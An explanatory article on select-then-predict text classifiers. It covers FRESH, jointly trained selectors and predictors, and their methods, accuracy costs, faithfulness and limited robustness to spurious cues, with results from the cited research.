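# Training models to use only the features an explanation selects, and whether this makes them more robust

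## What it means to let a model see only selected features

A text classifier assigns a piece of text one of a fixed set of labels, such as spam or not spam. Neural networks do this well, but it is hard to tell which parts of the text produced the label. One response is to build the classifier in two parts. A *selector* reads the whole text and keeps some of the words, and a *predictor* assigns the label from those words alone. Researchers call the kept words the *rationale* and show them to people as the explanation for the label. They usually compare this *select-then-predict model* with a *full-text model*, an ordinary classifier that predicts from all the words. The design was first meant to provide explanations that people could trust. Researchers later hoped it might also reduce mistakes on texts that contain misleading words, if the selector kept those words from the predictor.

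Much of the research uses beer reviews from the website BeerAdvocate, whose users rate a beer's appearance, smell, palate and taste separately. An invented example is "Pours a lovely amber, smells stale." The task is to tell whether the reviewer liked the beer's appearance, so the right label is "positive". Software first cuts the review into eight *tokens*, which can be words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Two of them, "lovely" and "amber", are the reason for the label. Some of the others could still help a classifier, because people who like the look of a beer tend to like its smell as well. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, report an average correlation of 63.5% between ratings of different aspects in this collection. A classifier can therefore do quite well on appearance by reading the remarks about smell. Such a remark is a *spurious cue*,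 which goes with the label in the training data without being a reason for it and may fail elsewhere. In the invented review, "stale" points to the wrong label.

### Why a heatmap can mislead

The common way to find out which words a full-text model relied on is to compute an *importance score* for each token and colour the text by score. Some scores come from gradients, which measure how much the output would change if a token's numerical representation changed slightly. Others come from attention weights, the numbers inside a transformer (the network design behind nearly all current language models) that set how much each position in the text draws on every other.

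*Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2020) describes a basic flaw in attention heatmaps. A transformer turns each token into a vector, then updates that vector at each layer with information from other positions. After a few layers, the vector at "amber" may hold information about the entire review. An attention weight on that position measures the importance of all the information in the vector, but the heatmap shows it as the importance of the single word.

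Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured how much information from different tokens mixes in the twelve-layer version of BERT, a Google language model. They calculated how sensitive the vector at each position was to every input token, and what share of that sensitivity belonged to the position's own token. The median share was 30.6% after one layer, 14.4% after six and 10.7% after the last. The position's own token was still usually the largest single contributor, and a simple linear mapping recovered the original word from the last layer's vector 93% of the time.

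Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, found a direction in the vector space of Pythia-2.8b, a small open language model, that tracks whether a text is favourable. They erased this direction while the model classified film reviews that contained a comma and that it had originally classified correctly. Erasing it at every token lowered accuracy from 100% to 62%. Erasing it only at the commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, nearly half of the full effect, because the model had gathered the sentiment of nearby words there. A heatmap drawn from the layers where this happens could highlight a comma without showing which words its sentiment came from.

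A sensible-looking heatmap is not evidence that the model relies on the features it highlights. Experiments in the 2026 paper *LLMs Explain't* included shuffling the token vectors and adding noise to the attention computation, and the resulting attention maps still looked linguistically structured.

Scores computed all the way back to the input tokens avoid the mixing problem, but they can still be uninformative. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied methods whose scores add up to the model's output relative to a baseline, and whose scores for the sum of two models equal the sum of the scores for each. Two of the most popular methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, have both properties. They proved that any such method can fail to beat random guessing about how a model behaves, including whether it uses a spurious feature. The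 scores may still be useful in a given case, but they are not enough on their own to establish how the model behaves. A survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), describes attribution for large language models as still largely an open problem.

### Selecting, then predicting

A select-then-predict model gets around much of this by controlling what goes in, instead of trying to work out afterwards what mattered. In the notation of Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, lightly adapted, the model *m* is:

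mask = selector(x)

m(x) = predictor(mask ⊙ x)

Here x is the text as a list of token vectors, and the *mask* is a list of ones and zeros of the same length. The symbol ⊙ means multiplication position by position, so a one keeps a token and a zero blanks it out. For the beer review, a good selector would produce this mask:

| Pours | a | lovely | amber | , | smells | stale | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
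| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The predictor receives "lovely amber" and predicts "positive". It can be a transformer of any complexity and mix its tokens as thoroughly as BERT does, but it has only these two to mix. This works only if the mask applies to the raw tokens. If the selector passed along its own vectors for "lovely" and "amber", those vectors could carry information about the stale smell, and masking the word "stale" would do little to hide it from the predictor.

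The idea of a rationale is older than this design. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, had a person highlight phrases in 1,800 film reviews that gave reasons to see or avoid the film. They used the highlights as extra training information, not to restrict what the classifier saw. They made copies of each review that each lacked a highlighted phrase, and trained the classifier to be less sure of its answer on the copies. Accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. Training on the highlighted phrases alone gave worse results than ordinary training, and even than training on the text that remained after the phrases were removed. The test reviews stayed whole, however, so this did not fully test a select-then-predict model, whose predictor gets selected text at test time too. Nine years later, Lei and colleagues built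 the first neural version, with a selector that learned without human highlights. Its training objective penalised wrong answers, long selections and scattered ones. When it kept 14% of the text to predict the appearance rating, 96.3% of the kept words came from sentences that people had labelled as being about appearance, compared with 80.6% for a model that picked words by attention weight.

### Faithful, plausible, sufficient

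That last comparison measures agreement with people, not whether an explanation is true of the model. An explanation is *faithful* if it identifies what the model used, and *plausible* if people find it convincing. A rationale is *sufficient* if one can reach the right answer from it alone.

These properties come apart more easily than one might expect. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, show a beer review, labelled positive for appearance, in which the selector kept nothing but a full stop. The predictor answered "positive", correctly. By the standard of this literature the rationale is faithful, because the full stop really was all that the predictor received. No reader would find it plausible. Whether it is sufficient depends on who has to answer: this predictor could, because the selector tended to keep full stops in positive reviews and not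 in negative ones, but nobody else could judge a beer's looks from a punctuation mark. (Liu and colleagues say that they cherry-picked the example. It shows that such a thing happens, not how often.)

The opposite failure is also possible. Suppose a model that sees the full text labels beers by the description of their smell, but a heatmap highlights "lovely amber". Those words are plausible and sufficient to predict the label, but the explanation is false because the model didn't rely on them.

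Jacovi and Goldberg give a harder case, using an invented film review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." A selector could learn to treat the word "Iran" as a sign of the label, then pass on only the word "disappointed", from which the predictor will produce that same label. The rationale looks reasonable, and it is faithful in the accepted sense because "disappointed" was the predictor's only input. But "Iran" determined the label, and the explanation doesn't show this to the reader. Faithfulness in this sense applies only to the predictor, not to the selector.

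### What the design guarantees

The design does provide an *exclusion guarantee*, meaning that the predictor receives no content from outside the rationale. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) calls this "certification of exclusion" and contrasts it with attention, where a token with a low weight can still have a large effect on the output. In a select-then-predict model, the predictor gives the same answer for any two texts with the same mask and the same kept tokens, even if their other tokens differ, unless randomness is deliberately added.

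According to the paper, unselected input makes no contribution to the prediction, a claim Liu and colleagues repeat. Taken literally, this is a little too strong. Changing the unselected word "stale" to "wonderful" in the beer review cannot change the answer if the mask stays the same. But the selector also receives "wonderful" and may produce a different mask, which would give the predictor different words and could change its answer. The guarantee therefore applies only once the mask is fixed, and does not cover how the selector arrived at it or rule out a *hidden signal*, where the choice of what to keep itself reveals the label.

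### The argument for robustness

*Robustness* here means keeping accuracy when misleading text appears, when the subject matter changes or when a spurious cue stops holding. Chen, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, set out why one might expect a select-then-predict model to have it: the selector can mask out distracting text and so shield the predictor. Spelled out, the argument runs:

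1. A cue that the selector masks out cannot sway the predictor.
2. The selector masks out spurious cues.
3. So the system as a whole resists spurious cues.

Only step 1, the exclusion guarantee, holds by design. Step 2 is a claim about what selectors learn, and there is good reason to doubt it. The selector usually learns from the same labels as any other classifier. Training rewards selections that help the predictor get those labels right, and spurious cues do help on the training data. *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025) describes this in terms of mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Selectors of this kind are trained to pick the part of the text with the highest mutual information with the label. When a spurious signal also scores high, they sometimes pick it instead of the real one.

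Lei and colleagues expected the strong correlations between ratings to confuse their model, so they filtered the data before training. For each aspect, they fitted a simple regression that predicted its rating from the other four and kept the reviews where this prediction was most wrong. This left 80,000 to 90,000 reviews per aspect, with weaker correlations between the ratings. They excluded taste, whose rating still correlated at more than 50% with the overall rating. The 96.3% figure for appearance comes from a model trained on this filtered data. It is good evidence that a selector can find the right sentences once people have weakened the spurious cue, but very little evidence about whether a selector would reject the cue unaided.

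Even if step 2 were true, step 3 would not follow from it alone. Suppose a selector drops every remark about smell. It still processes those remarks, and they may affect which remarks about appearance it selects. In a review that praises the colour and complains about the foam, a pleasant smell could lead it to pass on only the praise. The spurious cue would then determine the answer even though the predictor never receives it. This is the "Iran" problem again, but here it affects robustness instead of explanation.

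So the argument needs testing, and researchers have tested it in ways that make quite different demands on the selector:

- **Inserted text.** The tester adds a distracting sentence to a review without changing the right answer. Chen and colleagues append "The tea looks horrible" to a review that praises a beer's copper colour. In their illustration the full-text model gets the label wrong, while the selector leaves out "horrible" and the predictor stays right.
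- **A new domain.** The model trains on one kind of text and faces another, for instance beer reviews first and hotel reviews afterwards. There may be no misleading sentence to remove. The selector has to find the relevant words in a vocabulary it has barely met.
- **A cue whose link to the label breaks.** The model trains on reviews in which smell and appearance ratings agree, and the test reviews are ones in which they differ.

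The broken cue looks like the hardest of these cases for the argument. An inserted sentence about tea played no part in training, so the selector was not rewarded for keeping it. But the selector may have learned to keep a remark about smell because it helped during training. A model could therefore pass a test with inserted text and still fail when a familiar cue stops being predictive.

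## Scoring, selecting and retraining in separate steps

A selector and a predictor are hard to train together. The only feedback is whether the final label was right, so the selector needs a competent predictor to learn which words help, and the predictor needs sensible selections to learn the task. *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) calls this a "chicken and egg" dilemma. FRESH (Faithful Rationale Extraction from Saliency tHresholding), introduced by Jain and colleagues in 2020, avoids the problem by not training the two together. It takes importance scores from an ordinary classifier, uses them to shorten every text, and trains a new classifier on what is left.

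### The procedure

FRESH needs texts and labels, but no human highlights. It has five steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier, the *support model*, on the full texts.
2. Use the support model to give every token in every text an importance score.
3. Turn the scores into a mask with a fixed rule, for instance "keep the 20% of tokens with the highest scores".
4. Apply the masks, and train a new classifier, the predictor, on the shortened texts and the original labels.
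5. When a new text arrives, score and shorten it in the same way, and give the predictor only the shortened version.

The support model and the rule together form the selector. Every model in the experiments was BERT or a close variant of it, and Jain and colleagues fine-tuned only the top two layers because they had limited computing power.

They tried both gradient and attention scores. For attention, they used the special token that BERT adds at the start of every text, whose final vector determines the label. They took the attention weights from that token to all the others in the second-to-last layer and averaged them over the layer's attention heads. Where BERT had split a word into pieces, they added up the pieces' weights.

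### Why unreliable scores are good enough

Attention heatmaps can mislead as explanations of the model that produced them, but FRESH does not use attention to explain the support model. It shows the reader the words that the predictor received, however they were chosen. Even a selector that picked words at random would produce rationales that are faithful to the predictor, though they would be bad rationales.

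Bad scores therefore show up as lost accuracy. Suppose the support model gathers the sentiment of a sentence at a comma, as Pythia did, and the comma gets the highest attention score. The selector keeps the comma, but the predictor receives it without the vector that held the sentiment, so it has little information about the sentiment. If this happens often, the predictor does badly on the test set and the developer can see that something is wrong.

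Faithful scores may not even be desirable for robustness. If the support model relies partly on the word "stale" to rate a beer's appearance, an accurate scoring method will give "stale" a high score, and the selector will pass it on. FRESH makes the exclusion guarantee easy to obtain, but it gives no new reason to think the selector will exclude the right features.

### Choosing the words

In this example, the selector may keep three of the ten tokens in the sentence "The plot drags but the acting is superb throughout." The scores below are invented.

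| | The | plot | drags | but | the | acting | is | superb | throughout | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | .02 | .06 | .20 | .10 | .03 | .14 | .05 | .30 | .08 | .02 |
| Top three tokens | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Best span of three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The *top-k* rule keeps the k highest-scoring tokens wherever they appear, which here gives "drags acting superb". The *contiguous* rule adds up the scores in every run of k neighbouring tokens and keeps the run with the highest total. Here that run is "acting is superb", with .14 + .05 + .30 = .49, ahead of "is superb throughout" with .43.

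The span reads like English, but one of its three words is "is", and it leaves out the only criticism in the sentence. The top-k selection includes both opinions but omits "plot", so a reader might well think that the acting drags.

Jain and colleagues thought that top-k gave slightly better accuracy, but their results are mixed. With attention scores, top-k was ahead on two of five datasets and behind on one. With gradient scores, the spans were ahead on four. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021) got a clearer result in *Enjoy the Salience*, where they trained FRESH predictors with both rules using attention scores. Top-k scored higher on all five of their datasets, by one to five points.

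Whether attention or gradients did better also depended on the dataset. In the 2020 experiments, attention was well ahead on short film-review sentences (.81 against .70 on a scale where 1 is perfect) and on news topics (.91 against .86), while gradients did better on reading comprehension (.67 against .63). There seems to be no easy way to tell in advance which scores will work best, so the dependable way to compare scoring methods is to train a predictor with each. One possible shortcut is to give the support model only the rationale and see how far its confidence in its original answer falls. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, expected scoring methods that did well on this check to produce accurate FRESH predictors, but found a significant correlation in only a few cases. Each correlation compared just a handful of scoring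 methods, so the study could easily have missed a real relationship, but developers can't rely on there being one. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) also did not confirm that good results on checks of this kind predict when rationales will improve classification.

The length of the rationale is a more direct trade-off. A shorter rationale excludes more of the text and is quicker to read, while a longer one usually gives the predictor more information. Jain and colleagues kept 20% of the text by default. Where human highlights existed, they used the average length of those highlights, rounded to the nearest ten percent. For full-length film reviews this came to 30%, close to the 31% of the text that people had highlighted in the test reviews but well above the 9% in the training reviews.

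A fixed percentage also keeps the same share of every text, though some texts need more words than others. Jain and colleagues tried sharing one budget of words across a whole dataset, so that a text with many high-scoring words could keep more of them. They judged the results to be about the same, but this is true only for top-k. For spans, the shared budget did worse in all ten comparisons, significantly in five, and by as much as 4.3 points on the news articles.

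Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, went further and chose the scoring method, the length and the rule separately for each text. They deleted each candidate rationale from the text in turn and kept the one whose deletion changed the support model's output most. Deleting these rationales changed the output more than deleting those from any single scoring method. They did not train a predictor on these rationales, so it remains open whether the extra flexibility would make FRESH more accurate.

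The last choice is whether to use the scores directly or to train a separate selector that imitates them. The selector is another BERT model that predicts whether to keep each token. Training one on the score-based masks alone did not improve accuracy, but a selector can also learn from human highlights, even if people have marked only some of the texts. Jain and colleagues tried this with highlights for 20%, 50% and 100% of the training texts. The highlights helped a little on medical abstracts and not at all on reading comprehension.

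### What the restriction costs

Jain and colleagues tested FRESH on five English datasets:

- SST (the Stanford Sentiment Treebank) contains single sentences from film reviews, to classify as positive or negative.
- Movies contains whole film reviews, with the same two labels.
- AG News contains news articles on four topics.
- Evidence Inference contains abstracts of clinical trials, and the model has to tell how a treatment affected an outcome compared with an alternative.
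- MultiRC contains passages with a question and a proposed answer, and the model has to judge whether the answer is true.

They used macro F1 to compare FRESH with a full-text model and with two jointly trained designs, the 2016 model of Lei and colleagues and a 2019 model by Bastings, Aziz and Titov, both rebuilt on BERT. For each label, F1 combines the share of the model's predictions of that label that were correct with the share of true cases it found. Macro F1 is the average over the labels. The table shows the score for the best version of each method, with the lowest and highest scores across runs from different random starting points (*seeds*) in brackets.

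| | SST | AG News | Evidence Inference | Movies | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of text kept | 20% | 20% | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Full text | .90 (.89–.90) | .94 (.94–.94) | .73 (.73–.78) | .95 (.93–.97) | .68 (.68–.69) |
| FRESH | .81 (.80–.82) | .91 (.90–.91) | .68 (.59–.73) | .94 (.93–.95) | .67 (.66–.67) |
| Lei and colleagues | .74 (.47–.84) | .92 (.90–.92) | .53 (.45–.56) | .87 (.80–.91) | .64 (.61–.65) |
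| Bastings and colleagues | .60 (.58–.62) | .77 (.18–.78) | .50 (.38–.60) | – | .44 (.30–.55) |

The paper's summary describes FRESH as performing nearly as well as the full-text model, which is fair for some datasets but not for SST. The two labels are equally common in the SST test set, so macro F1 is close to accuracy there. The error rate rises from about 10% with the full-text model to about 19% with FRESH, or roughly 160 extra mistakes on 1,821 test sentences. On Movies it rises from about 5% to 6%, or about two extra mistakes on 199 test reviews.

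Text length probably explains much of this difference. An SST sentence has 17 words on average, so the predictor receives three or four of them. A Movies test review has almost 800, so 30% is around 240 words, which is longer than many complete reviews. AG News articles are also short, at about 30 words, but a few names are often enough to identify the topic.

The small loss on MultiRC is less impressive than it looks, because the full-text model was not very good at the task and had little accuracy to lose. FRESH also shortened only the passage, so the predictor still received the full question and proposed answer. Some of its .67 score may therefore not depend on the rationale.

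On SST, FRESH's main advantage over joint training was consistency. The model of Lei and colleagues scored between .47 and .84 depending on the seed, though its best run beat every run of FRESH. It also needed a search over 20 combinations of settings each time the target length changed, which FRESH did not need. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the jointly trained models. Some of them blank out token vectors, which Jain and colleagues themselves note may hurt a transformer whose lower layers stay fixed. The best result was also picked from four versions of FRESH but only two of each rival.

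Later tests found both larger and smaller losses. In *UNIREX*, Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2021) ran FRESH on e-SNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. FRESH scored 72.9 (± 8.7), compared with 90.8 for a model that read everything. Adding human highlights brought the score to 73.4, with an even wider spread. Word selection is likely to do poorly on this kind of task because the answer depends on how the two sentences relate, and a single missing word can change it.

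All of these models are small by today's standards. In *Evidence-Anchored Overdose Death Prediction from Death Investigation Reports*, Gupta, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured the loss in performance with two language models of about 8 billion parameters. These two models had to predict from an investigator's report whether a death was a suspected overdose. The selector was a small medical language model that extracted whole sentences relevant to expert-defined signs, such as injection equipment at the scene. It was trained to match the majority vote of three larger language models on which sentences to extract, so the method was not FRESH, though it did train the selector and the predictor separately.

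With Llama-3.1, macro F1 fell from .811 on the full report to .778 on the extracted sentences. With Qwen3 it barely changed, from .766 to .765. Both models did best, at .829 and .831, when they received the full report and the extracted sentences together. Judged by F1 alone, then, the extracted sentences were more useful for highlighting evidence than for restricting what the model reads. But when a model also reads the full report, there is no guarantee that its prediction ignores the unselected sentences.

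The same work gives an example of a separate selector failing. In one overdose case, the selector extracted the remark that no illicit drugs were found and the family's statement that the dead person was not known to use drugs or alcohol. The classifier then classified the death as not a suspected overdose. Gupta and colleagues attribute the error to the extraction step and suggest that an expert could catch such errors by reviewing the extracted sentences before the classifier uses them.

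### Better scores

Much of the loss on SST came from the scores. Later attempts to reduce that loss keep the same procedure and change either the scoring formula or how the support model trains.

In *Enjoy the Salience*, Chrysostomou and Aletras added a penalty to the support model's training that grows as its attention departs from a separate ranking of keywords. The ranking came from TextRank, an older algorithm that links words appearing near each other and scores a word highly if it has links to other high-scoring words. Although TextRank does not use the labels, the FRESH predictor improved from .83 to .87 on SST and from .48 to .53 on a set of tweets. When they replaced the keyword ranking with one that scored every word equally, SST accuracy was .82, so the gain came from the keywords. There was no significant change on AG News, Evidence Inference and MultiRC, where ordinary attention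 scores had already brought the predictor within about a point of the full-text model.

In 2022, Chrysostomou and Aletras compared five scoring formulas. Scaled attention, which multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight, did best in most cases. It gives a position a high score only if the model attends to it and changing that attention would change the output. On SST, scaled attention reached 87.7, compared with 76.8 for Integrated Gradients and 81.1 for plain attention, which almost exactly matches the 2020 result. On long film reviews from IMDB, with 2% of the text kept, scaled attention scored 87.9 and Integrated Gradients 59.7, not far above guessing. Integrated Gradients has formal properties that plain attention lacks, but they evidently did not make it a good selector.

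In *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification with Robustness Improvement*, Li, He and colleagues (2023) instead changed how the support model was trained. They made its output less sensitive to small changes in the token vectors, and trained its attention to agree with its Integrated Gradients scores. Training took 2.1 times as long. The robustness in their title is resistance to small perturbations, not to spurious cues.

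| SST, 20% of tokens kept | Source of the scores | Full text | Selected words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, 2020 | Attention | 90 | 81 |
| Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2021 | Attention | 91 | 83 |
| Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2021 | Attention guided by keywords | 91 | 87 |
| Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2022 | Scaled attention | 90.1 | 87.7 |
| Li and colleagues, 2023 | Scaled attention, less sensitive support model | 89.7 | 88.9 |

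Training details differ between papers, so the gap within each row is more informative than a comparison down the last column. That gap shrank from nine points to less than one with three or four words per sentence. But on three sets of Amazon product reviews, Li and colleagues' best predictors still scored 2.2 to 4.5 points below the full-text model.

However, all of these results come from test texts of the same kind as the training texts, so some of the improvement could come from selecting spurious cues more reliably. The 2022 study also tested FRESH on kinds of review absent from the training data, which is a harder test.

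Chan and colleagues thought that hiding text from the classifier would usually reduce accuracy, so they let it read the whole text while a learned extractor marks the important words. Training pushes the classifier to give the same answer when given only the marked words, and to become less confident when they are missing. This makes the marked words more likely to be the ones that matter, but the unmarked words can still affect the answer.

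### What people could tell from the rationales

Jain and colleagues also had people predict labels from the rationales alone. They took 100 random test items from each of Movies and MultiRC and showed every rationale to three paid online workers. The workers chose a label, then rated their confidence and how easy the text was to read. The table shows how often the majority vote was correct.

| Source of the rationale | Movies | MultiRC |
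|---|---|---|
| Human highlights | .99 | .87 |
| FRESH, contiguous | .92 | .69 |
| FRESH, top-k | .87 | .65 |
| Lei and colleagues, contiguous | .88 | .57 |
| Lei and colleagues, top-k | .84 | .66 |
| Random span | .84 | .65 |
| Random words | .65 | .58 |

On Movies, workers who read a random span covering 30% of a review could tell whether the reviewer liked the film with .84 accuracy. Guessing would give .50, so random spans account for 34 of the 42 points by which FRESH's spans beat guessing. The other eight points amount to eight reviews in a sample of 100, so they could be partly luck.

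This also weakens the Movies result for the trained predictor. If most long stretches of a review reveal the verdict, the predictor's .94 on selected text is not strong evidence that the selector found the important part. The published comparison does not include a predictor trained on random spans, which would show how much the scores contributed.

The results with scattered words show more clearly that the support model's scores find words that carry sentiment. On the Movies reviews, people labeled 65% correctly from random words and 87% from FRESH's top-k words. The scores helped much less on MultiRC, where FRESH's spans beat random ones by only four points. Both were far below the 87% that people reached with human highlights, so the selector often missed the sentences a person would need.

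Readers rated FRESH's spans as more readable than its top-k words. On a five-point scale, the spans scored 3.88 on Movies and 3.68 on MultiRC, compared with 3.63 and 2.50 for the top-k words. Choosing spans may therefore mean giving up some accuracy for a more readable explanation.

### What stays unexplained

A FRESH rationale for a film review can be a block of 240 words, and the method cannot identify which of those words mattered. Jain and colleagues acknowledge this, as well as the deeper limitations that FRESH does not show why the selector chose a particular rationale or how the predictor used it.

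The example "drags acting superb" shows both gaps. Suppose the predictor labels it positive. The reader knows that no other words reached the predictor. But the ranking that put "drags" ahead of "but" came from a support model that takes the whole sentence as input and is as opaque as any other full-text model. The reader also can't tell whether the predictor weighed "drags" against "superb" or ignored "drags". Colouring the three words by importance would bring back the problem with heatmaps on a smaller scale.

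## Training the selector and the predictor together

In FRESH, the predictor's mistakes have no effect on the selector. In joint training, both parts learn from the same labels at the same time, and when the predictor gets a review wrong, the error changes the selector too. The selector can then learn to keep words that are useful to the predictor.

The mask makes joint training difficult because neural networks learn from gradients. Software calculates how the error would change if each parameter changed slightly, then adjusts the parameters to lower the error. Suppose the selector scores "amber" at .47 and keeps every word above .50. Raising the score to .48 changes neither the mask nor the error, so the gradient is zero even if keeping "amber" would lower the error.

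### The original objective

Lei and colleagues had the selector give each word a probability of being kept, and drew masks at random from these probabilities. For a mask z, a text x and a correct rating y between 0 and 1, the cost is:

cost(z, x, y) = (predictor(z ⊙ x) − y)² + λ₁ Σ zᵢ + λ₂ Σ |zᵢ − zᵢ₋₁|

The squared term is the prediction error. The sum after λ₁ counts the kept words, so it penalises long selections. The sum after λ₂ counts the places where the mask switches between keeping and dropping, so it penalises scattered selections. For example, "lovely amber" and the separated words "lovely" and "smells" are both two-word selections, but the first has two switches and the second has four.

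For the beer reviews, λ₁ was between .0002 and .0004, and λ₂ was twice as large. With λ₁ at .0003, selecting one unbroken run of 20 words (about 14% of an average review) adds a penalty of .0072. The full-text model's squared error was .0087, so the penalty is about as large as the error.

Training should minimise the average cost over all the masks that the selector might draw, but a review of 145 words has more than 10⁴³ possible masks. Lei and colleagues therefore estimated the gradient from a few samples, using a method called REINFORCE. It relies on a short piece of algebra, in which ∇ is the gradient with respect to the selector's parameters:

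∇ Σ p(z|x) cost(z) = Σ cost(z) ∇p(z|x) = average of [cost(z) ∇log p(z|x)]

The mask has no useful gradient, but the probability of drawing it does. Software can draw a few masks, run the predictor on each and average the results. Suppose it draws "lovely amber" with a loss of .01 and "smells stale" with a loss of .30. The update lowers the log-probability of both masks, with thirty times as much weight on "smells stale". Because probabilities add up to one, "lovely amber" becomes more likely over many draws.

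These estimates are noisy because the loss is computed for the whole mask. When a mask keeps twenty words, one draw does not show which of them helped. In the learning curves for smell, the selector did poorly for the first few *epochs* (passes through the training data) before it began to find the right sentences. In the end, 95.1% of the words it kept came from sentences about smell. For *palate* (how the beer feels in the mouth), the figure was 80.2%.

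### Getting a gradient through the mask

Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, allowed mask entries to take values between zero and one, but made exact zeros and ones common. Their method, HardKuma, is named after the Kumaraswamy distribution. It produces each mask entry in four steps:

1. The selector outputs two positive numbers, a and b, which set the shape of the distribution.
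2. Software draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and computes k = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a).
3. It stretches the result to run from −0.1 to 1.1, so t = 1.2k − 0.1.
4. It replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1.

If a and b are both 0.5, draws of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 give mask entries of 0, 0.575 and 1. About 16% of draws give exactly 0 and 21% give exactly 1. Other values of a and b can put nearly all the probability at one end.

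The randomness comes from u, which does not depend on the selector, so whenever an entry lies between 0 and 1, software can calculate how a small change in a or b would alter it. The probability of an exact zero has a simple formula, so the expected length of the rationale has a gradient too. Bastings and colleagues used this to aim for a chosen length, raising the length penalty when selections were too long and lowering it when they were too short. With 7% of the text kept, precision on palate was 89.8%, compared with 80.5% for their own version of the 2016 model.

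A mask value can stay fractional at test time, so the predictor may receive a word at 57% strength, for example, which a plain highlight would not show. A value of zero still removes the word completely, so the predictor is guaranteed not to receive excluded words.

Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, started from a different idea. An information bottleneck is a representation that retains as little as possible about the input while still predicting the label. Their method, known as VIB (variational information bottleneck), selects whole sentences and minimises this loss:

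loss = average of [−log q(y | z ⊙ x)] + β Σ KL(pᵢ ‖ π)

KL(pᵢ ‖ π) = pᵢ log(pᵢ/π) + (1 − pᵢ) log((1 − pᵢ)/(1 − π))

Here q is the probability that the predictor gives to the correct label, pᵢ is the probability that the selector keeps sentence i, π is the share of sentences the developer wants to keep, and β sets the weight of the penalty. If π is .2, a sentence with a 20% chance of being kept adds nothing to the penalty. A sentence with a 0% chance adds .22 and one with a 100% chance adds 1.61, before multiplying by β. The selector should therefore give a sentence a high chance of being kept only when this reduces the prediction error enough to outweigh the added penalty.

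Despite its name, the penalty does not measure how much information the kept sentences contain. Paranjape and colleagues point out that a mask of all ones is independent of the text but removes nothing, so they use a low π to discourage it. To let gradients pass through the mask, they add random noise to each log-probability and apply a steep S-shaped function, which gives values close to zero or one.

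VIB's clearest benefit was control over how much text was kept. With a target of 25% of the sentences on MultiRC, VIB kept 26% and a more conventional length penalty kept 11%. VIB was also more accurate than the length penalty on film reviews, at 84.0 against 81.8, but the model given the full text reached 91.0.

Guerreiro and Martins (2021), in *SPECTRA*, did away with random draws altogether. The selector gives each word a score sᵢ, and an optimisation step then finds the mask that maximises

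Σ sᵢzᵢ + Σ rᵢzᵢzᵢ₊₁ − ½ Σ zᵢ²

while keeping the total of the mask entries within a budget. The rᵢ terms reward keeping neighbouring words. The squared term lets the mask change gradually as the scores change, so it has an exact gradient, while many entries still come out at exactly zero.

In a simple case without the reward for neighbours, four words have scores of 1.4, .6, .5 and −.3, and the budget is two. The best mask is 1, .55, .45 and 0. If the third word's score rises a little, its mask entry rises and the second word's falls. The same text always produces the same mask, though here too some words reach the predictor at partial strength.

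Averaged over five seeds, SPECTRA scored .91 on hotel reviews (range .90 to .92). The 2016 model trained with REINFORCE averaged .66 when it kept the top-scoring words. HardKuma scored .90 on the hotel reviews and matched SPECTRA's .80 on SST, although it had scored only .60 on SST in the tests by Jain and colleagues. Guerreiro and Martins had tuned HardKuma carefully and used its own rule for choosing words at test time, which they found critical to good performance. Its poor result in the FRESH comparison may therefore be due more to the set-up than to the method.

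### Keeping everything or nothing

A jointly trained selector can stop selecting in any useful sense. Early in training the predictor knows little, so no choice of words lowers its error much, but every dropped word reliably lowers the length penalty. If that penalty is too strong, a plausible sequence is:

1. The selector drops more and more words, because this is the easiest way to reduce the cost.
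2. The predictor receives almost blank texts and learns to give the same average answer every time.
3. The sampled masks contain too few words to show which ones would have helped, so the selector keeps nothing.

If the penalty for selecting words is too weak, the selector keeps adding them, because extra words usually help the predictor a little, and the system turns into an ordinary full-text model. When Bastings and colleagues tried to steer the 2016 model towards a target length automatically, training became unstable, and in some cases the selector kept every word.

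Plotting the share of text kept during training would show either failure as a line that settles at 0% or 100%. Accuracy is much less useful for detecting these failures. In Guerreiro and Martins's experiments, one attention-based method without a length limit kept an average of 60% of the words on SST. The share ranged from 14% to 100% across its five runs, yet their scores all lay between .81 and .82.

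Empty rationales can be just as hard to notice. On the beer reviews, some HardKuma runs selected no text, and agreement with human highlights ranged from .00 to .90 across seeds. Yet the worst run had a squared error of .020, compared with .016 for the best. Beer ratings probably vary so little that a constant guess has a low error.

### Interlocking

A selector can also choose a reasonable amount of text but take it from the wrong part of the input. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* calls one cause of this *interlocking*. Suppose every review has one sentence about smell and one about looks, and the label is the smell rating. The sentence about looks also helps predict the label because the two ratings are correlated, but it is weaker evidence.

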